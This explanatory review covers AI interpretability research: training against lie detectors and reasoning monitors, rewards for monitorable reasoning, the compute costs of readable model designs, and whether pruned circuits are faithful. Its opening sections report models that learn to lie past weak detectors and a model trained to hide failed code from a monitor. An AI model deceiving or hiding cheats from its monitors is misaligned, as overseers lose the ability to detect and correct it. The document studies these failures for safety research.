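In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that this research should not be taboo. He says that all training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins are safe to use. His argument is mainly about signals from a model's activations, and he accepts that training on written reasoning has turned out to be very different from training on outputs. He notes that gradient descent usually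 finds the easiest solution, so a detector doesn't have to be impossible to fool if good behaviour is easy enough to learn.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes some evidence for this, from an experiment by the research group FAR with lie detectors that read activations. In one form of reinforcement learning, models trained with a detector that caught less than about 70% of lies went on to lie more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point. As in the invented example, a moderate improvement in detection can change which strategy the model learns, although nobody knows whether the same threshold would apply to written reasoning.

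The kind of reward also matters. The same post cites a framework by Kaufmann and colleagues that compares rewards for the reasoning text with rewards for the output. The two conflict if text that scores well can't describe the work needed to produce the output, as when cheating raises a model's output reward but writing about the cheating lowers its text reward. In their experiments, conflicting rewards reduced monitorability and were hard to optimize. DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in a consistent language seems much less risky by this standard, since a model can describe a cheat in one language as easily as in two.

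The post concludes that developers should probably train on some detectors, if they are strong and varied, and keep others for evaluation. Several commenters reply that developers need at least one test that is unlike anything they have trained on, and that written reasoning is the best candidate. One of them, Bronson Schoen, adds that companies tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Both sides want to keep some tests out of training, so much of the dispute is about whether any other test is good enough to replace written reasoning.

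Training can also act on the reasoning without using a monitor's verdict. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows. For each prompt x, they sample several pairs of reasoning z and output o, and the reward for a pair is

(1/length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, z′))]

where the average covers all the reasoning texts z′ sampled for that prompt. Suppose there are four texts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own text and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the term in brackets is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the term would be zero. A model could raise this reward by giving its words private meanings, so the method also penalizes changes in which outputs follow a given text.

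They tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hide failed programming solutions from a monitor. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model for longer reasoning instead produced reasoning of about the same length but raised detection to only 3.9%, so length explains little of the gain. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats, which suggests that keeping reasoning readable is easier than making it readable again after training has rewarded concealment.

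## Whether the price of readable structure grows with model size

Readable structure can require more computing power, reduce capability and take up people's time. The first two measure the same gap, either as the extra computing a readable model needs to match an ordinary one or as how much worse it performs on an equal computing budget. The two measures can give very different numbers. Madsen and colleagues fitted a curve to ordinary autoregressive models in which the loss is proportional to C^−0.06, where C is the amount of computing. On that curve, a design that needed 100 times as much computing to match an ordinary model would have a loss only about 32% higher on an equal budget. People's time has to be counted separately, because a model that takes little computing to train can still take years to read.

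If the bypass argument is right, the gap should widen as models grow, as it did for SoLU without the extra LayerNorm. Even a design that needed ten times as much computing at every size wouldn't show that legibility and scale conflict.

### How OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers

Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python code written by larger OpenAI models. Most of the sparse models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. During training, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix. If they kept half, for example, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.1, 0.4 and −1.2 would be left with 0.9 and −1.2. The optimizer still calculates updates for deleted weights, so a deleted weight can return if its update is large enough to survive the next cut.

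Training begins with a dense network and tightens the limit on nonzero weights over the first half of the run, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit also applies to the vectors that represent tokens. One component stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. A person can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

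To measure readability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens. In one, the model chooses whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to determine whether a variable holds a set or a string, which it can only tell from the line that created the variable.

For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could do the job. They counted each neuron as a node, along with each channel (a single dimension) that a layer reads, writes or uses inside its attention calculation. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A search procedure learned which nodes to keep by minimizing

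task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The researchers froze every deleted node at its average activation, so it could no longer respond to the input. They aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. When the researchers deleted only a circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell sharply. These tests leave some doubt about whether a pruned circuit works the way the whole model does.

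### From an opening quote to a closing one

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes its first step, which encodes single quotes in one channel of the residual stream and double quotes in another. The circuit then uses two neurons in the first MLP layer. One detects quotes and is positive for either kind of opening quote, while the other identifies the quote type and is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.

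An attention layer then copies the quote type to the end of the string. Attention compares a number at the current position, the query, with a number at each earlier position, the key. It copies information, called the value, mostly from the positions where query times key is largest. Here the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the neuron that detects quotes, and the value comes from the neuron that records their type.

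Suppose query times key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at four other tokens. Softmax gives the opening quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or 99% of the attention. If the opening quote's value is +1, the final position receives about +0.99 and the model predicts a double quote; a value of −1 gives about −0.99 and a single quote.

The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of those edges. Gao and colleagues think that with so few edges, someone could work out the circuit from the weights alone, without knowing the task.

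The team is less hopeful about a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts the team left out of the description have another 1,217.

The description was still good enough to correctly predict that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Lengthening the list also caused this mistake in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that they use a similar method.

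### What happens as sparse models grow

The size of a weight-sparse model can be measured by its total number of weights or by how many of them are nonzero. Gao and colleagues varied both. When they allowed more nonzero weights without changing the total, the models became more capable but their circuits grew larger. Increasing the total while keeping the nonzero count fixed made the models more capable and their circuits smaller.

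The second result occurs because a wider network spreads the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons, since all the additional weights are zero. A million nonzero weights spread over 1,000 neurons give each neuron 1,000 connections on average. With 10,000 neurons, each has only 100, so it is easier to read. Training also has more places to put each connection, which helps the model perform better. Within the range the team tested, larger models therefore offered a better tradeoff between capability and legibility, contrary to what the bypass argument suggests.

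However, the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. An ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has at least a hundred times as many. Gao and colleagues still described this as a challenge in the version of the study they presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* also listed it as unsolved.

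Training on more text lowered the models' loss but generally made their circuits larger, and so less legible. To improve both, a developer with a bigger budget would have to make the model wider rather than train it longer. This is a small sign that optimization pressure can reduce legibility in a model whose size and sparsity stay the same. Steerling's named concepts, by contrast, matched their labels better after training on more text.

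Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other functions, especially on harder tasks. Gao and colleagues offer two explanations. A little superposition may always be useful, in which case scaling would not remove it. Or the models may have been too narrow, since they had thousands of channels, whereas sparse autoencoders often have millions of features.

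Their measures of legibility also gave conflicting results about sparsity. The team tested whether each node in a circuit could work as a switch with two values, which would make it easier to explain because its exact strength wouldn't matter. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the sparsest model isn't necessarily the easiest to understand.

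### Why zeros are expensive

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. For scale, Steerling-8B's main training run took 21 days on 320 GPUs. A run 100 times as long on the same GPUs would take almost six years, and one 1,000 times as long would take about 57 years.

Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and a block that is nearly all zeros takes as long as a full one. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that handle such blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its other circuits, which can skip zeros. By those figures, skipping zeros should be faster when fewer than one weight in 16 is nonzero. In the team's tests, it was faster only below about one in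 100.

Training adds another difficulty because the optimizer has to calculate an update for every weight, including those at zero, to decide which to keep. The team thinks better software could reduce the inefficiency considerably, and that fewer idle neurons would make training more efficient. But it argues that no chip could remove the disadvantage entirely, because a chip built for scattered weights would need wiring from any memory location to any calculating unit, which takes up space that a chip built for dense weights can use for arithmetic.

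For these reasons, Gao and colleagues doubt that weight-sparse models will ever match the most capable models. They would like to build a series of weight-sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns in them that also occur in dense models. OpenAI also suggests extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, or finding more efficient ways to train for legibility.

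The study estimates that this kind of legibility multiplies the resources required by 100 to 1,000. That range does not show whether the multiple rises as models grow.

### The cost of Steerling's concept module

Steerling's concept module is far cheaper. By the formula that Madsen and colleagues give, it adds

12dn + 12dR + 6Rm

operations per token during training. Here d is the width of the hidden state, n is the number of named concepts, m is the number of unnamed ones, and R is the number of shared directions from which the model builds the unnamed ones. For Steerling-8B, this comes to about 1.8 billion operations. The whole model used about 56 billion per token, so the module accounts for about 3% of the computing. Labelling the training text with concepts probably added about another 2%, given that the labelling model has 0.6 billion parameters and processed 1.5 trillion tokens.

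The module's share falls as models grow. If the hidden state doubles in width, the module needs twice as much computing, but each transformer layer needs about four times as much. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), adding the concept parts to a much smaller model, with 623 concepts, raised its size from 4.21 million to 6.07 million parameters. Those parts made up 31% of the total, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. These comparisons assume that larger models don't need more concepts. If the concept library had to grow in proportion to the hidden state, most of the advantage would disappear.

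The module might also make the model less capable for its budget. Guide Labs' fitted loss exponents show no sign of a growing penalty, but they come from much smaller models. For Steerling-8B, the main evidence is a comparison with six open models. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks and the individual scores on two of them, MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

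| Model | Average (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that Steerling is competitive for the amount of computing it used, since the other models used 2 to 16 times as much. The scores are consistent with that, but they depend heavily on training data. Steerling beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average only because of the two mathematics benchmarks. On the other five, it averages 61.8%, compared with 64.0% for LLaMA2 and 64.3% for DeepSeek. Before a final phase of training that added mathematics and code, Steerling's GSM8K score was 14.0%, about the same as LLaMA2's.

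Some of Steerling's weaknesses are also unrelated to concepts. During training, Guide Labs hid a growing share of the text, up to about 80%, for Steerling to restore. Steerling's MMLU score peaked halfway through the main run and then fell by about a quarter, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the hiding schedule. The final phase used a gentler schedule and raised the score from about 30% to 46%, but a model trained on a better schedule from the start might have scored higher still.

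The gap was wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. Before tuning, Steerling scored about a tenth below the average of the five models it was compared with. After tuning, it averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the average of the same five. The benchmarks and tuning methods differed, so the wider gap doesn't show that the concept module made tuning less effective.

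### Why the two designs give different answers

Steerling's module and weight sparsity make very different parts of a model readable. The module sits after the last transformer layer. It can show that the concept "football" added 4 to the score for "goal", but not how the model identified the text as being about football. The layers that did this are still dense, and superposition can form in them as freely as in any other model. The module carries only a small penalty because it restricts so little of the model.

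Weight sparsity restricts every layer. In the quote circuit, a person can follow the calculation from the opening quote to the prediction. But the model lacks most of the dense connections that let ordinary networks pack many calculations into the same neurons.

Whether the module's shrinking share of the model is an improvement therefore depends on what a developer wants to know. A developer who wants to know which concepts influenced each word can find out with relatively less overhead as models grow, but one who wants to know how the model reached those concepts faces an unreadable part that grows much faster than the readable part.

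### Designs between the two

ParityTransformer puts a readable stage inside every layer but leaves the weights dense. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) built models in which each MLP layer receives only a combination of a few features from a very long list. Loading such a list from memory would be slow, so the model calculates each feature's direction from its number in the list. Each coordinate of the direction is positive or negative depending on whether a certain selection of that number's binary digits contains an even or odd count of ones. This makes any two directions nearly perpendicular. The directions have no meaning at first, and training determines what each one represents.

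Mack and colleagues trained models of two sizes on 20 billion tokens each, then trained ordinary models until their losses were within 1%.

| | About 200 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the ordinary model needed | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Combined ratio | about 14 | about 8 |

The overhead fell as the model grew, which is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't isolate size. Both ParityTransformers saw the same amount of text, so the small one had about 100 tokens per parameter and the large one about 15. If the overhead grows during training, the larger model would look better because it had trained less for its size. The comparison also covers only two sizes, and the design leaves attention layers without a readable stage. Mack and colleagues tried adding one there and found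 that it made the features harder to interpret.

Part of the slowdown came from engineering. One version of the small model trained 16 times as slowly as an ordinary model when the team put a conventional feature list in every layer, but only about twice as slowly with calculated directions.

Another option is to limit how many neurons can be active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 five-layer models on short children's stories. They varied the width of the MLP layers from 256 to 16,384 neurons. In most of the models, only the 8, 16, 32 or 64 most active neurons in each layer could pass on their output. The loss roughly followed

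L = 1.70 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015

where M is the layer's width in units of 256 neurons and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

The main sparse model needed 8,192 neurons per layer, with eight active at a time, to reach about the same loss as an ordinary model with 1,024. The sparse model's neurons were much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each neuron from the text that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new examples. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the ordinary one, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

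Korznikov and colleagues think this points towards larger readable models, but they did not vary the number of layers or the width of the residual stream. Adding neurons also became less useful in the widest models. In those with eight active neurons, 23% of the neurons almost never fired.

Memory can set a limit before compute does. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) describes a readable version of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The readable version expands a vector of 768 numbers to about 55,000, most of them zero, and performs about as well as the original. The layer that does this makes the image half of the model only 14% larger, but training has to gather the long vectors from many chips at once, and the team couldn't make them any longer on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory.

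Some kinds of readable structure might add no cost, because developers already use them to save money. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, are cheaper to run than dense models of similar ability. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the experts, the groups of neurons in such models, are less polysemantic than the MLP layers of dense models and often specialize in narrow linguistic tasks. This fits what Elhage and colleagues expected, which was that such models would have less superposition. But Korznikov and colleagues note that the units inside the experts still respond to unrelated things, so the gain in legibility is only partial.

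In a survey of readable language models, Gao and colleagues describe designs with hundreds of thousands of very small experts. These designs have trouble spreading work evenly, and many experts can end up unused. The survey also describes Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection is a curve that a person can plot. The drawbacks of this readable design do seem to grow with size. Hou and colleagues found that such networks often became slow, unstable and less accurate than ordinary ones as the models or their inputs grew.

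The table compares the four language-model designs with the most detailed figures on the tradeoffs of readable structure. The last column mixes different measures, so it gives only a rough ordering.

| Design | What people can read | Largest size tested | Cost relative to an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling's concept module | The last step before the output | 8 billion parameters | About 3% of training computing; effect on capability not isolated |
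| Sparse Transformer | Neurons in MLP layers | About 21 million MLP weights in the main model | 8 times as many MLP neurons for equal loss |
| ParityTransformer | Inputs to MLP layers | 1.3 billion parameters | 8 to 14 times the computing for equal loss |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Individual connections | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing for equal capability |

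The penalty for readable structure depends much more on how much of the model people can read than on the model's size. None of these studies found a ratio that clearly rises with scale. However, only Guide Labs and Mack et al. compared readable and ordinary language models at more than one overall size, and both comparisons are confounded.

### The time it takes to read a model

Gao and colleagues spent a researcher-day on each of three simple-looking circuits, including time spent removing some unnecessary nodes by hand. For any one task, this work should get easier in a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights, because the circuit is smaller. But a more capable model can do many more things, and each may need its own explanation, so the total time can rise even if each circuit takes less time.

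Steerling limits each token to 160 concept terms, so explaining one token doesn't take longer in a bigger model. But a 650-token answer could have about 100,000 terms. A person would look only at the largest ones, which is reasonable unless many small contributions add up to a large effect.

Language models can do some of the reading, as they did for Guide Labs and for Korznikov and colleagues. But features built into a model aren't always easier to describe than features extracted afterwards. When Mack and colleagues had a language model describe features and tested the descriptions, they scored 0.80 for ParityTransformer, and 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary models. ParityTransformer did better on other tests. For example, the researchers had to edit fewer of its features to change a prediction.

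Gao and colleagues expect that, even under optimistic assumptions, the circuits for complex behaviour in a capable model would be too large for people to understand without automated help. They add that capable models might do some tasks in ways that have no simple description. More efficient training wouldn't make those parts of a model easier to understand.

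## Whether the readable part does the computing

A short explanation saves no time if the model doesn't work the way the explanation describes. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. A circuit can be small and accurate on its task yet leave out most of the method the full model uses. A concept layer can also account for most of an output's score without showing why that output scored higher than the alternatives.

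### Tests of faithfulness

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablation. They overwrite the activations of everything outside the circuit and check whether the model can still do the task. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two scores. Let m be a measure of performance, such as how far the score for the right word exceeds the score for the wrong one. Then

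faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" means that every node is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the margin between the two words is 4 in the full model and 0 with every node ablated. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model gives 0.4 without the circuit, the completeness is 0.1.

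Both scores depend on what replaces the ablated activations. Zero ablation sets them to zero, while mean ablation sets each one to its average over many texts. If a neuron's activation always stays between 9 and 11, mean ablation removes only the small variation around 10. Zero ablation also removes the constant 10, which later layers may depend on, and can put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

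Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, checks what a node represents, which neither of these methods does. Suppose someone thinks a certain neuron records only whether the first person in a sentence is female. The test replaces the neuron's activation on a sentence about Mia with its activation on a different sentence about Rita. If the explanation is right, the model should predict about as well as before. For the parts of the model that are irrelevant under the explanation, the test uses activations from randomly chosen sentences.

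### A replication of the sparse circuits

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated OpenAI's weight-sparse experiments on small models trained on simple stories. The models had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, or a period or question mark to end a sentence. On the two pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model with the same task loss, as OpenAI had found. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret.

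The researcher then tried a nonsense version of the first task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the correct word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes. The nonsense circuit's larger size is somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is very few for a behaviour the model had no reason to learn.

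Some nodes also had different roles before and after pruning. In one pruned circuit, a node's activation at the end of the sentence depended on the gender of the first name, and the node lowered the score for "him" when that name was female. In the full model, its activation there didn't depend on the first name at all. Another node distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. In the full model, one attention head focused on the name. Pruning removed the parts that direct its attention, so it attended equally to every word. The head still worked because the only information left for it to copy came from nodes active on names.

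The researcher also tested circuits on new kinds of prompt. In "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ___", the right word is "him", to match Leo. The researcher pruned using only sentences where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These methods give different answers when both people have the same gender. On such prompts, the full model gave the right word a probability of 81%, counting only "him" and "her", so it can't have been relying on the second method.

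The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right word a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. Someone who examined one of these circuits would have found a clear, simple rule that the full model doesn't follow.

Zero ablation may have made these problems worse. OpenAI used mean ablation, but the researcher switched to zero ablation because it usually produced much smaller circuits. The researcher later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, although it needed about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The failures therefore don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits are wrong.

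### How pruning finds the wrong circuit

Pruning can create a behaviour by removing whatever normally cancels it. Suppose that after a male name, ten nodes each raise the score for "is" by 1 and ten others each lower it by 1. In the full model, the effects cancel and "is" remains unlikely. If a search keeps only the first ten nodes, the score rises by 10. A large model has so many nodes that a search can probably find a set that performs almost any simple task.

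Normalization can make a small circuit look stronger than it is. A normalization layer divides the residual stream by its overall scale before the model makes its prediction. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.5 in the direction of the right word, for a total of 10, and the stream's scale is also 10. After division, the signal is 1. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes, their total is 1. But pruning also removes most of the other activity in the stream, so the scale might fall to 1 as well. The signal after division would then be 1, as it was with all 20 nodes.

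The researcher tested this by holding the scale at its value in the full model, which in the example would reduce the signal from the two nodes to 0.1. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits also worked better on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one. Fixing the scale therefore removes one way pruning can mislead, but it doesn't make the circuits reliably faithful.

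A commenter who works on splitting models' weights into simpler components suggested a stricter test. If the nodes outside a circuit are irrelevant, it shouldn't matter how many of them the researcher ablates. In this test, the researcher ablates a random selection of them and leaves the others active. In the example with "is", leaving five of the ten opposing nodes active would cut the score from 10 to 5, which would show that the circuit is unfaithful.

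An adversarial version searches for the selection that does the most damage. The commenter warned that such a search could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in particular prompts, so it should use one selection for a whole batch. The replication's author thought causal scrubbing was a step in the right direction but might be too strict.

The author emphasized that these results show a flaw in the pruning method and are only weak evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile. But much of the evidence for sparse training comes from pruning, including OpenAI's finding that sparse models need one-sixteenth as many edges. It is still unknown whether that advantage would hold under a stricter test. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit has better support, because researchers used its description to correctly predict a mistake that the full model makes on long nested lists.

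### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied individual weights without pruning the model. They removed one weight at a time, left the rest intact, and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then examined those places and wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

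The researchers tested each rule by switching the weight on only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping the weight only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, it recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply reduces the increase to 0.0008, it recovers 20%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8.

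A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to at most half of the text. A rule that picked places at random would usually score 0.5 or less. The strictest version of the test also required a high average score across ten new samples of text and a clear margin over a baseline for uninterpretable weights.

| Model | Same text (%) | One new sample (%) | Strictest test (%) |
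|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse model from the replication | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Its dense counterpart | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The gap between sparse and dense models widened as the test became stricter, which suggests that many of the rules for dense models had matched coincidences in one piece of text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML abstract apparently about the same study, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those ranges match the results of the test on one new sample, which is less strict than the test in the last column.

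Weights with larger effects were also easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changed the loss by at least 0.0001 passed the strictest test. The dense models had hardly any weights with individual effects that large.

These results are better evidence for sparse training than the size of pruned circuits is, because they describe how weights behave in the full model. But about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Some may have a clear role that the rules couldn't express, since most rules used only one word or its immediate neighbours. For example, one weight in OpenAI's quote circuit reduces the chance of a closing quotation mark while a string is still open. Its best rule scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, but 0.83 when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

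A rule also specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does. In one neuron that is active on numbers, separate weights respond to numbers with one, two or three digits. Someone who knew all nine of its rules would still have to work out what the rest of the model does with the neuron's output.

### Sparse circuits in an ordinary model

A single weight may be the wrong unit of analysis for a dense model, which can spread one function over many weights. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained without any constraint for readability. The main task they studied was subject-verb agreement, as in "the secretaries near the cars have".

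They scored each neuron by how much its activation changed between singular and plural versions of a sentence, multiplied by an estimate of its effect on the verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and mean-ablated the rest. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, counting the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two. The model has about 459,000 neurons.

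Earlier comparisons suggested that circuits of neurons were much larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders. Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference came from measuring the outputs of MLP layers, which mix the neurons' contributions. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's effect, the neuron circuits were about as small as the autoencoder circuits.

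*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites similar evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a more recent model. Arora and colleagues suggest that changes to MLP layer design may have made language models sparser in this sense, though the changes weren't made for readability.

The commenter on the replication suspected that cancelling effects could also explain recent results on neurons, but hadn't checked. The replication's author expected circuits chosen by estimated effects to be more faithful than pruned ones, because the selection doesn't directly search for the nodes that give the lowest loss. This is plausible, but effects could still cancel when nearly every neuron is mean-ablated.

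Another experiment by Arora and colleagues is less open to this objection because it changed only a few neurons and left the others in place. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found 257 influential neurons. They picked 23 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the other groups also had the expected effects, except that changing a group related to states in general didn't alter the model's first choice. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

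The model therefore appears to identify Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, and people can find that step without special training. However, the 23 neurons were hand-picked and are a minority of the circuit, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A neuron can also belong to many circuits, so its role in one task doesn't establish what it does in general.

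The connections between neurons are much harder to read than the number of neurons suggests. For the verb task, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, while OpenAI's quote circuit has nine. Ordinary training may already limit how many neurons matter for a task. The tasks and the definitions of a connection differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that sparse weights make it possible to trace how those neurons affect one another.

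### What Steerling's contribution score leaves out

Steerling's concepts are part of the formula for its output scores, so they can be identified without pruning. Concept contribution measures the share of a score that comes from named and unnamed concepts rather than the leftover term. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's release announcement, reported a contribution above 84%. The company took this as a sign that the model's output depends mainly on the concepts, so editing them changes what the model does.

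Two invented examples show how a high value can mislead:

| Named | Unnamed | Leftover | Net score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 89% |
| 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 91% |

In the first, concepts account for 89% of the total, but only 22% comes from named concepts. In the second, the named and unnamed parts cancel, so the net score equals the leftover term. The contribution is still 91% because the formula ignores the signs.

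It also treats each possible word separately, whereas the model's output depends on the differences between the words' scores. Suppose the concepts add 8 to the scores for both "goal" and "match", and the leftover term adds 1 to "goal" and nothing to "match". The concepts then contribute 89% of the score for "goal" and 100% of the score for "match", but "goal" scores higher only because of the leftover term.

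Changing the unnamed concepts can raise contribution without making the named ones clearer. Madsen and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model. Contribution was about 0.80 when the unnamed concepts shared 256 directions and about 0.90 when each had its own. The named concepts matched their descriptions equally well in both versions.

*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) partly answers the concern about unnamed concepts. It reports that the company could easily find thousands of recognizable concepts among them, including ones for British spelling, typographical errors and broken Unicode. The unnamed share matters less if people can name most of the important concepts. But naming them requires interpreting the model after training, which the named concepts were supposed to make unnecessary.

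### Whether the concepts cause the prediction

In *Steerling-8B*, changing a concept's value while keeping the other parts fixed changes the output score by a known amount. In that sense, a critical post about the release is wrong to argue that training concepts to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions.

But the leftover term partly supports the objection. The named, unnamed and leftover parts always add up to the transformer's final hidden state, so deleting the whole module from the finished model wouldn't change any predictions unless someone had edited the concepts. The module affects the model mainly through training, which sometimes drops parts of the leftover term or replaces predicted concepts with correct labels. This encourages the transformer to produce hidden states that the concepts can describe.

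*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier design that avoided this problem. Its module passed only the named and unnamed parts to the output layer, so every prediction had to go through them.

Guide Labs tested how much Steerling depends on the leftover term by removing it from the finished model. Performance on several benchmarks changed only slightly. This is stronger evidence than the contribution score, because without the leftover term the model can use only its concepts. But the test doesn't separate named concepts from unnamed ones, and multiple-choice benchmarks could miss damage to the model's writing.

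The result also contrasts with an experiment in which Madsen and colleagues trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters that never had the leftover term. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for a model with the term. The term may matter more during training than afterwards, or the larger model may need it less.

Even if every output score came from named concepts, the unreadable layers before the module might select the word "goal" first and then activate "football" because that concept raises the score for "goal". The explanation would correctly describe the concept's effect but reverse the order of the computation.

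Steering experiments also suggest that a concept can work differently before and after the module. Madsen and colleagues added concepts' directions to the transformer's earlier layers to make the model write about those concepts. On average, this made the intended concept more present in the text than prompting for it did, but the writing was worse. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly they added the directions. They attribute this to the model never having encountered such changes in training, and steering improved after they trained the model to respond to them.

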